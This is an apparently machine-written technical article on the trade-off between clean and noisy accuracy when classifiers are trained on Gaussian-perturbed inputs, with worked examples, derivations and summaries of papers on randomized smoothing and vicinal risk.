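# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in training classifiers on randomly perturbed inputs

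## Noise training and the accuracies it trades

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class on a fixed list. Noise training fits a classifier to labelled examples by adding fresh random numbers to the input at every training step while keeping the label unchanged. The resulting classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on noisy inputs than one trained without noise, but it sometimes makes more on clean inputs. This is the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

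The size of the trade-off varies a good deal between experiments. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models, among them several versions of one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. Compared with ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise lowered the network's accuracy on clean test pictures from 94.85% to 93.32% and raised its score on pictures with fairly strong Gaussian noise from 44.2% to 83.4%. Other experiments report a larger loss on clean inputs, and some report a gain on both clean and noisy inputs. The central question is therefore when improving accuracy on noisy inputs lowers accuracy on clean ones, and what determines the size of the loss.

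### The objective and one step of training

A neural network classifier takes an input $x$ and outputs a list $F(x)$ of probabilities that add up to one, with an entry $F_y(x)$ for each class $y$. Its answer is the class with the largest entry. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln F_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. If a network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. If noise shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises to 0.511, although the answer is still cat. Cross-entropy depends on how much probability the correct label gets, so it can change while accuracy, which depends only on which entry is largest, stays the same.

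Noise training minimises the average of this loss over the data and over the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\;\ell\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\delta$ is a vector with one entry per input coordinate (for a colour image, one per pixel and colour channel). Each entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, wrote the same average as an integral, with squared error as the loss. Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*, describe a wider family of methods, vicinal risk minimisation, which replaces each training example with a distribution of nearby examples. Noise training is the case where the inputs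 follow a Gaussian distribution around the original and the label stays the same.

A program cannot compute the inner average exactly, so it samples. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* (early 1990s), Koistinen and Holmstrom describe the basic method of picking a training example at random and adding a random noise vector to its input while leaving the label unchanged. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues use a modern version for their CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). In each step, the program adds separately drawn noise to each image in a batch of 128, runs the network on the noisy images and computes the loss against the original labels. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

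Ford and colleagues go through the training set 200 times, so the network receives about 200 different noisy versions of each picture. In the textbook chapter *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, Reed and Marks (1999) explain that this helps because a network that never receives the same input twice cannot simply memorise its training data, and because averaging over the noise smooths the function it learns.

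Experimenters set $\sigma$ in different ways. Ford and colleagues draw it at random between zero and an upper limit, so some training images are nearly clean, while *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) holds it fixed. The noise can also be non-Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues also trained on uniform and Laplace noise, and *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) replaces Gaussian noise with impulsive noise, which contains occasional very large values.

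### What each accuracy counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Noisy accuracy is the share it gets right after random noise is added, averaged over the noise. Adversarial accuracy is the share it gets right after a bounded perturbation chosen to cause an error.

Ford and colleagues describe noisy and adversarial accuracy geometrically, using the error set, which is the region containing all inputs the classifier gets wrong. Noisy accuracy depends on how much of the noise distribution around an input falls inside the error set, and adversarial accuracy depends on the distance from the input to the nearest point in the set. A small error set that comes close to many inputs can therefore lower noisy accuracy only slightly but adversarial accuracy a great deal. Both measures rely on the assumption that the perturbation leaves the true label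 unchanged, which fails once the noise is strong enough to hide the object in the picture.

Finding the nearest error exactly is not feasible for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps that raise the loss while keeping the total change within the size limit. A stronger attack might succeed where this one failed, so the measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Adversarial training uses the same search to find a damaging perturbation for each training example, then fits the network to the perturbed examples.

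Papers define noise scores differently. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counts a noisy copy as a success when the network gives it the same answer as the clean input, whether or not that answer is correct. A network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust by that definition. Zhang and colleagues require the correct label but score only the inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise, which can change a ranking. With Gaussian noise at their setting of 0.08, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network scores 96.68% and the noise-trained one 92.23%. However, the PGD-trained network classifies only 83.83% of clean pictures correctly, and the score leaves out the rest. If each network's failures on clean pictures also count as errors under noise, the order reverses, with roughly 81% of all test pictures correct for the PGD-trained network and roughly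 86% for the noise-trained one.

### The length of noise and the direction of an attack

The squared length of a Gaussian noise vector in $d$ dimensions averages $d\sigma^2$, so its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A 32×32 colour image has $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ coordinates. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise is about 13.9 long. Nearly every draw is within about half a unit of that, because large and small entries balance out over thousands of coordinates.

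The direction of the noise, however, is random. Along any fixed direction, the noise moves the image by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is 0.25 here regardless of $d$. An attacker can aim the whole perturbation in the direction most likely to cause an error. Suppose a flat boundary between right and wrong answers lies 0.5 away from an image. A perturbation barely longer than 0.5, aimed straight at the boundary, causes an error every time. Random noise almost 28 times as long crosses the boundary only when its component in that direction exceeds two standard deviations, which happens in about 2.3% of draws.

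For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise, $\mu$, determines the distance to the nearest error, which Ford and colleagues give as $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image, while a typical noise vector at that level is 5.54 long. Networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula by running PGD around test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most of the distances they found were close to the flat-boundary prediction. Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on the noise level and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

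Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already drawn a clear theoretical distinction between robustness to random perturbations and robustness to adversarially chosen ones. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, showed that for a linear classifier with random weights, the length of random noise needed to cause errors grows as $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary, where $d$ is the input dimension.

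The length of the noise vector also matters for clean accuracy. Almost no noise vectors are close to zero, so a network trained at one fixed, moderately high $\sigma$ is trained on practically no clean images. Cohen and colleagues stress the converse, that an ordinary network has been trained on no noisy images and will not necessarily label them correctly. Either network has to generalise beyond its training inputs when tested on the other's. Moreover, the best classifier for noisy inputs need not be the best one for clean inputs.

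Cohen and colleagues also use noise at prediction time. From the trained network, which they call the base classifier, they build a smoothed classifier that returns the class the base classifier predicts most often over noisy copies of the input. They use the vote shares to compute a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

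### Two measures of disagreement

Cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label. Several later training methods also compare predictions with each other, across noisy copies of one input, and for that they need a divergence: a number that is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

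In the cat picture example, the prediction is $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ for the clean copy and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ for the noisy one, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.226$. The order of the two predictions matters, since $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \approx 0.311$. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a class to which $p$ gives positive probability. When $p$ is a fixed label, KL divergence and cross-entropy differ only by the label's entropy, which is constant, and they are equal if the label puts all its weight on one class.

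The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and can compare more than two distributions. It is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies, where the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The average of the two cat predictions is $(0.75, 0.25)$, with entropy 0.562. The predictions have entropies 0.325 and 0.673, which average 0.499, so the divergence is about 0.063. For two equally weighted distributions, it cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Mangla and colleagues note that AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of an image, penalises this divergence between its predictions.

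### From small samples to certified defences

Researchers first used noise training to reduce overfitting, in which a flexible network fits the chance features of a small sample. Koistinen and Holmstrom trained a network with 44 adjustable weights on a two-class problem, using as few as 44 training examples. At that size, ordinary training gave a test error of 28.1%, and training on ten times as many noisy copies reduced it to 18.9%. The best possible classifier for this task has an error of 11.6%. With 176 examples, noise training reduced the error from 21.0% to 14.5%. The test inputs had no added noise, so here noise training improved clean accuracy. Koistinen and Holmstrom warned against choosing the size of the noise blindly, and set it by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out examples.

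Bishop credits Webb with showing in 1993 that small input noise acts like an extra penalty in the loss. Bishop himself reduced that penalty to a standard form that favours smooth functions. An (1996) showed in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* that weak noise on the outputs changes the objective only by a constant and so cannot help, whereas noise on the inputs pushes the network towards a smooth function.

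Zheng, Song and colleagues revived the idea in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) with a different aim, to keep a network's outputs stable when an image is compressed, resized or cropped. Plain noise training lowered their score on an image-ranking task from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 5,065 at $\sigma = 0.2$. They attributed the drop to underfitting, the opposite of the earlier problem of overfitting. Their stability training computes the task loss on the clean image only and penalizes any difference between the outputs on the clean and noisy copies. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared this method with ordinary data augmentation on ImageNet. They found that it performed as well or better against specific distortions, with fewer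 harmful side effects.

Researchers also trained classifiers on noise to defend against attacks. Lecuyer and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used mathematics developed to protect personal data to guarantee predictions against small perturbations. Li and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, combined stability training with noise at prediction time, but based their guarantee only on the noise at prediction time. Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest radius that the vote shares can justify. Their guarantee is useful only if the base classifier copes with heavy noise, so they train it on noise. Heavier noise lowers the smoothed ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images, from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

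Results for networks without voting are less uniform. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that training on ordinary distortions, including Gaussian noise, mostly preserved clean accuracy and raised it on CIFAR-10, though Gaussian noise lowered it on two collections of animal and bird pictures. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies both the noise level and the share of training images that receive noise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stays fairly stable at $\sigma = 0.1$ but declines at 0.3 and 0.5, with larger declines as the noisy share grows. Adding noise to just 5% of the training images already substantially improves accuracy on noisy ones, so much of the benefit is available without the full loss of clean accuracy.

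## How noise changes the best classifier to learn

Noise training is ordinary training on a different distribution of inputs. With Gaussian noise, the network learns to label randomly perturbed copies of each input. The classifier with the lowest possible error on these copies, the noise-optimal classifier, can differ from the clean-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the original inputs. When they differ, a network can lose clean accuracy by succeeding at its training objective. Even when they are the same, it can lose clean accuracy because it is too small to represent the best classifier or has too few examples to find it.

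### Training on blurred data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $n$ training examples, which amounts to assuming that no other inputs ever occur. Vicinal risk minimisation spreads each input over a vicinity instead, and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, call the resulting average loss the vicinal risk. With Gaussian vicinities it is

$$R(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\big(F(z),y_i\big)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x_i)\,dz,$$

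where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of Gaussian noise at level $\sigma$. A noisy copy $z = x_i+\delta$ has exactly the density $\varphi_\sigma(z-x_i)$, so this is the noise-training objective for a finite training set.

With unlimited data, the clean inputs have some density $p(x)$ and the noisy inputs have the density

$$p_\sigma(z)=\int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx.$$

This operation is a convolution, which photo editors also use to blur pictures. Here it blurs the distribution of pictures rather than the individual pictures, which look grainy. Every noisy input in a cloud keeps the label of the clean input at the centre. Where clouds from different classes overlap, the same noisy input can therefore have different labels, even if every clean input has only one.

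Noise training changes only the inputs, while some other methods also change the labels or change only the labels. As Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples*, label smoothing keeps the inputs in place and spreads some probability to the wrong labels, while MixUp blends two inputs and blends their labels in the same proportion. The vicinity can also be something other than a single Gaussian. For speech recognition, Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, combined white noise with filters that pass or remove bands of frequencies.

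Chapelle and colleagues also show that adding noise to the data has the same effect as smoothing the loss. If an input lies on the correct side of a flat boundary, at distance $m$ from it, noise causes an error with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging over the noise therefore replaces the error count's jump from zero to one at the boundary with a smooth change, so an input just on the correct side counts as nearly half an error.

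Even very weak noise affects which classifier training selects. If a straight boundary can separate the training classes, many such boundaries have zero training error without noise. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the boundary with the lowest vicinal risk approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, is designed to find this boundary directly.

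### The noise-optimal prediction

Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that a clean input $x$ has label $k$. For an unambiguous photograph, it is one for the correct class and zero for the rest. A clean input $x$, its label $k$ and a noisy copy $z$ occur together with density $p(x)\,\eta_k(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)$. The network receives only $z$, which could have come from many different clean inputs. Adding up over all of them and dividing by the total density at $z$ gives the probability of label $k$ given the noisy input:

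$$q_k(z)=\frac{\int \eta_k(x)\,p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx}{\int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx}.$$

This is an average of the label probabilities at nearby inputs. The weight of each input is its data density times the density of the noise that would move it to $z$, so inputs that are common or close to $z$ count for more.

At each $z$, the average cross-entropy of a prediction $F(z)$ exceeds its lowest possible value by $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,F(z))$, so it is minimized when $F(z)=q(z)$. The noise-optimal classifier predicts the class with the largest $q_k(z)$, while the clean-optimal classifier predicts the class with the largest $\eta_k(x)$.

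For a finite training set, the integrals become sums over the training examples. Each example adds weight $\varphi_\sigma(z-x_i)$ to its own label, and the best classifier picks the class with the largest total. This is a Parzen-window classifier, which Chapelle and colleagues identify as the minimiser of vicinal risk when the choice of function is unrestricted. A network with unlimited capacity and perfect training would make the same predictions.

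The formula becomes simpler if the data density is constant over the whole range from which noise could plausibly have reached $z$. Then $p(x)$ cancels and $q_k(z)$ is the convolution $\int \eta_k(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx$, the label function averaged over the noise. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) uses this convolution for any data distribution, on the grounds that the noise is independent of the clean input. But the derivation needs the noise to be independent of the noisy input, and the two are dependent. For example, a noisy input far from all the data must have received a large noise vector. The paper's formula is therefore exact only where the density is constant, and elsewhere it can pick the wrong class, as a small example shows.

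### A rare class between two common ones

Suppose inputs are single numbers. Class A consists of the points −1 and +1, each with 45% of the data. Class B has the remaining 10%, spread evenly over the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. The classes do not overlap, so a classifier can reach 100% clean accuracy by answering B on the interval and A at the two points.

With noise of $\sigma = 0.6$, the density of noisy inputs from class A at $z=0$ is $0.9\,\varphi_\sigma(1)\approx 0.149$. The density from class B is about 0.065, which is its 10% share divided by the interval's length of 0.5, times the 32.3% chance that the noise stays within 0.25 of zero. A noisy input at zero is therefore an A about 70% of the time. The probability of B is highest at zero, so the noise-optimal classifier predicts A everywhere. Its accuracy is 90% on both noisy and clean inputs.

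A classifier with 100% clean accuracy has to answer B on the interval, and its best choice everywhere else is A. Noise moves 8.7% of the A inputs into the interval and leaves 31.4% of the B inputs inside it, so the classifier labels 91.3% of the A inputs and 31.4% of the B inputs correctly. Its noisy accuracy is $0.9\times 0.913+0.1\times 0.314\approx 0.853$. Switching to the noise-optimal classifier gains nearly 5 percentage points on noisy inputs and loses 10 on clean ones, even though each classifier is optimal for the kind of input it was chosen for.

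The conflict depends on the noise level:

| Noise level σ | Where the noise-optimal classifier answers B | Its clean accuracy | Its noisy accuracy | Best noisy accuracy with 100% clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.37 to 0.37 | 100% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.45 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 95.7% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.60 | nowhere | 90% | 90% | 85.3% |

At $\sigma = 0.3$, the same classifier is best on both clean and noisy inputs. Just below $\sigma = 0.4$, the noise-optimal classifier starts to assign the edges of the B interval to class A, which lowers its clean accuracy. By about 0.47, it assigns the whole interval to A. At 0.45, its clean accuracy is more than four points lower than the clean-optimal classifier's, while its noisy accuracy is only 0.3 points higher.

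In the same example, the plain convolution can fail because it ignores class frequencies. Suppose the label function is B on the interval and A everywhere else. At $\sigma=0.6$, the convolution gives B a probability of 32% at zero, however common B is. If B made up 90% of the data instead of 10%, the correct probability at zero would be 97%.

If class B shrinks to the single point zero, the conflict disappears. A classifier that outputs B at exactly zero and A everywhere else is right on every clean input. It also loses no accuracy on noisy inputs, because continuous noise has zero probability of moving an input exactly to zero. Narrow intervals come close to this limit. When B spans −0.025 to 0.025, the best classifier with 100% clean accuracy reaches 89.6% accuracy on noisy inputs.

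However, training with noise does not favour this classifier, because the loss is the same whatever the network predicts at zero. A network that varies smoothly will predict A there, as it does on both sides. A similar exception is possible in principle for digital photographs. Their pixels take a limited set of values, and adding Gaussian noise almost never produces values in that set, so a program could recognise clean images from their exact pixel values and apply a separate rule to them. In practice, the conflict therefore applies to classifiers that give similar outputs for nearly identical inputs.

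With very strong noise, most of the detail in the data drops out of the noise-optimal prediction. When $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances between clean inputs, expanding the Gaussian weights gives approximately

$$q_k(z)\approx \pi_k\left(1+\frac{z\cdot(\mu_k-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average input of that class and $\mu$ is the average of all inputs. Only the class averages and frequencies still matter. In the example, both classes have an average of zero, which leaves only the frequencies, and A wins. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) finds this behaviour in trained networks. On three collections of small greyscale images (handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters), a model built from class averages closely matched the networks' average outputs under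 strong Gaussian noise. It also reproduced the fall in clean accuracy as the noise grew.

### When the two classifiers agree

Clean accuracy can stay at 100% even when the clouds overlap. Suppose two equally likely points of different classes are a distance $D$ apart. The noise-optimal classifier predicts the class of the nearer point, so it is correct on both clean points at every noise level. It misclassifies a noisy input only when the noise component along the line between the points exceeds $D/2$ toward the other point. The other components don't affect which point is nearer, so the lowest possible noisy error is $\Phi(-D/2\sigma)$ in any number of dimensions. For $D=1$, this error is 2.3% at $\sigma=0.25$ and 30.9% at $\sigma=1$.

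Unequal frequencies can bring the conflict back. If one point has 90% of the data, the boundary moves towards the other by $(\sigma^2/D)\ln 9$, and it passes the rarer point once $\sigma$ exceeds about $0.48D$. The classifier then predicts the common class on both sides of the rare point. In the A/B/A example, class B is rare and has A inputs on either side. The gap between separate regions of one class, which Pal and Sulam call the interference distance, also matters when a classifier votes over noisy copies of an input.

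Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) give a more general condition for agreement in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. They study the worst perturbation within a limited set around each input, and assume that the most probable label is the same throughout that set. The clean-optimal classifier then gives one answer across the set, so its worst-case error equals its clean error. Any other classifier's worst-case error is at least its own clean error, which is at least the clean-optimal classifier's. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the same classifier therefore minimizes both errors.

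The conclusion also holds for random perturbations, but the second step needs a different argument. The worst-case inequality no longer applies, because the average error over perturbations can be lower than the clean error. But the label depends only on the clean input, and noise adds no information about it. For a given $x$, no answer is correct more often than the most probable label, and the clean-optimal classifier still gives that label after any perturbation within the set. Its noisy error is therefore as low as possible.

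Gaussian noise never satisfies the condition exactly, because it can move an input to any point. The condition nearly holds when the noise rarely moves an input far enough to reach another class. It is also stricter than necessary, since the two-point example violates it and still has no conflict.

The condition concerns the most probable label at the perturbed input, and that label can change even when the object in the picture does not. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) separates relevant perturbations, which change the true class, from irrelevant ones, which do not, and constructs trade-offs for both. In Liu's constructions with irrelevant perturbations, the perturbation alters a feature strongly correlated with the label.

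Gaussian noise can make the best classifier nearly ignore a feature that is perfectly reliable on clean inputs. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each input has a large feature and a small one. The large feature is +5 or −5 and has the correct sign for the class 90% of the time. The small feature is +0.1 or −0.1 and always has the correct sign. A classifier that uses the sign of the small feature has 100% clean accuracy, but when noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$ is added to each feature, its accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.2)\approx 58\%$. The best classifier for noisy inputs relies almost entirely on the large feature and gets about 90% on both clean and noisy inputs.

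### The shortfall of a real network

The clean error of an actual noise-trained network splits into parts. Write $E(f)$ for the clean error of a classifier $f$. Let $f_c$ and $f_n$ be the clean-optimal and noise-optimal classifiers, $g$ the best classifier for noisy inputs that the chosen network can represent, and $\hat g$ the one that training on a finite sample actually produces. Then

$$E(\hat g)-E(f_c)=\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f_c)}_{\text{overlap}}+\underbrace{E(g)-E(f_n)}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{E(\hat g)-E(g)}_{\text{data}}.$$

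The overlap term cannot be negative, and neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. The capacity and data terms can be positive or negative, because training selects for performance on noisy inputs and might happen to improve performance on clean ones. The data term also includes any error that arises because the training procedure fails to find the best weights. To compare noise training with ordinary training, one would subtract the corresponding capacity and data terms for a network trained without noise.

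We can't tell from a loss of accuracy alone which term caused it. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* reports that training on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$ reduced average accuracy even on test images with equally strong noise. More overlap would cause this drop, and so would a network without enough capacity for the harder task.

### Fewer labellings within reach

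A large network trained without noise can memorise arbitrary labels. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, argue that training with noise reduces this ability. They model the noise-trained classifier as the vote described above, in which every training input votes at $z$ with weight $\varphi_\sigma(z-x_i)$, and ask which labellings of the training inputs the vote can produce.

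Their main theorem establishes a threshold for the noise level. For Gaussian noise, the level is below the threshold as long as every training input $x_i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)<1.$$

The left side is the combined weight of all the other inputs at $x_i$, relative to the weight of $x_i$ itself. Below the threshold, every input outweighs the others combined at its own position, so the vote reproduces any labelling. Above it, at least one input weighs less than the others combined at its own position. If that input is labelled −1 and all the others +1, the vote returns +1 everywhere, just as it does when every label is +1. Since two labellings now give the same result, the vote can no longer produce every possible labelling.

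Gao and colleagues illustrate this with nine points in the plane, one labelled differently from the rest, and noise spread evenly over a disc. With a disc of radius 1/8, no point's noise reaches any other point, and the vote labels all nine correctly. With radius 2, noise from three neighbours reaches the differently labelled point, and the vote gives it their label instead of its own.

Standard results in learning theory show that choosing from a smaller set of possible labellings takes fewer examples, so training accuracy becomes a better guide to test accuracy. The restriction does no harm if the set still contains the correct labelling, but otherwise some error remains however long training continues. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) derive error bounds for vicinal risk, in which the complexity of the original set of functions controls that of the noise-averaged set.

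Gao and colleagues tested the idea on networks by randomly assigning labels from 0 to 9 to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. They trained a small network for 200 passes through the data and repeated the experiment 30 times with new labels. The network reached 100% training accuracy every time without noise, but with noise its training accuracy fell steadily as $\sigma$ rose. Test accuracy stayed around 10%, the same as guessing, because random labels have no pattern that generalises.

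Random labels are a severe test, since similar digits are no more likely to share a label than different ones. Real labels mostly agree between neighbours, so a classifier that lets neighbours influence each other loses less accuracy and may even correct an occasional labelling mistake. The experiment shows that noise makes memorisation harder, but not that the theorem's threshold is the reason. A network of limited size, or one that learns more slowly under noise, would also fit fewer labels within 200 passes.

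The threshold may be too high to matter at common noise levels. If 49,999 other training inputs all lie at distance 10 from a given one, their combined weight exceeds one only when $\sigma$ is above $10/\sqrt{2\ln 49{,}999}\approx 2.15$. Common noise levels for images with pixel values from 0 to 1 are between 0.1 and 1, so the threshold would matter only if some training inputs were much closer together. If they are not, a sufficiently large network could still fit every label under noise, and any failure to do so comes from the actual network and its training.

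### Too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues looked for a drop in accuracy that neither overlap nor capacity could explain. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean test accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, although the network reached 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images and so evidently had enough capacity for the training set. They also thought small changes to an image were unlikely to change its most probable label, which made overlap an unlikely cause. The main remaining explanation was generalisation from a finite sample.

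They reproduced the effect in the simple problem of predicting one number from another, where the solution is known. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and for these the correct output equals the input. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and share its correct output. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, so small perturbations never change the correct answer.

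With few examples, ordinary training finds a straight line. The line is slightly wrong near the whole numbers but correct at nearly all inputs, including whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training has to produce flat steps around the training points, which makes the curve more complicated and leads to large errors where there are no examples. As the sample grows to cover all the steps, the gap in error between the two methods closes, and adversarial training eventually has the lower error. The gap comes from the data, because the training problem is convex and so has no false minima where the procedure could get stuck.

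Raghunathan and colleagues also replaced the worst perturbation with randomly sampled ones, and the increase in error with small training sets remained. This result applies most directly to noise training. It shows that random perturbations can increase error, but not by how much for images. The experiment sampled perturbations from a fixed set of three points around each whole number, which differs from Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 figures are specific to adversarial training. In those experiments, the gap in clean error narrowed as the number of training images increased, and the researchers expected more data to close it.

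In the staircase problem, an ordinary model trained on a few labelled examples can label more, previously unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training on the larger set removes most of the loss in clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which this method reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% adversarial accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training without the extra images.

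When training data is scarce, perturbations can also lower the error on clean inputs. When Raghunathan and colleagues flattened the staircase into a horizontal line, the robust solution was also the simplest, and adversarial training had the lower clean error because it averaged out random errors in the training outputs. Chapelle and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used an approximation to Gaussian vicinal risk to train a linear classifier to separate handwritten ones from other digits. With 500 training images, the classifier's test error was 2.79%, compared with 3.34% for a support vector machine. With 2,000 images, the errors were 2.08% and 2.94%.

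*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) works out both effects for a simple task, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution from noisy copies of a sample. Stronger noise reduces overfitting by making the estimate depend less on any single example. But stronger noise also widens the mismatch between the training and test distributions and makes the estimate more sensitive to the particular noise drawn. Increasing the number of copies of each example reduces this sensitivity, but the mismatch remains.

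## The smoothness penalty that noise adds to the loss

The noise-optimal classifier is the target of noise training when data and network size are unlimited. For any network with smooth outputs, averaging the loss over weak noise is nearly the same as training on clean inputs with an added penalty that mainly limits how fast the outputs change with the input. This penalty helps explain why the same noise can raise one network's clean accuracy and lower another's.

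### The second-order expansion

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on one example as a function of its input, with the label and the network's weights held fixed. For a small displacement $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Each noise coordinate has mean zero, so the gradient term averages to zero. The coordinates are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so $\delta_i\delta_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and to zero otherwise. Only the diagonal of $H$ contributes:

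$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. It is positive where the loss curves upwards around the input, as at the bottom of a valley, so noise raises the average loss there. For Gaussian noise, the first neglected term is of order $\sigma^4$.

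The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian, as *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the penalty becomes $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, which acts only in directions where the noise varies. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use this version for magnetic recordings of brain activity in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*. They add realistic traces of eye movements and heartbeats, so the penalty falls only on sensitivity to those disturbances.

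The penalty depends on whether the noise has zero mean. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) expands the loss for impulse noise, which overwrites pixels and so removes local information from an image, and finds a term proportional to the gradient as well as one for the curvature. The gradient term can remain because the noisy images do not average out to the original.

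### Squared error and Tikhonov regularisation

Suppose a network has outputs $f_k(x)$ and targets $y_k$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\sum_k(f_k-y_k)^2$. Differentiating twice gives the penalty

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k\Big[\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert^2+(f_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2 f_k\Big],$$

where $\nabla^2 f_k$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f_k$. The gradient penalty, $\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert^2$, is never negative. The curvature term, $(f_k-y_k)\nabla^2 f_k$, can have either sign and has no lower limit, which makes the full expression unsafe to minimise directly.

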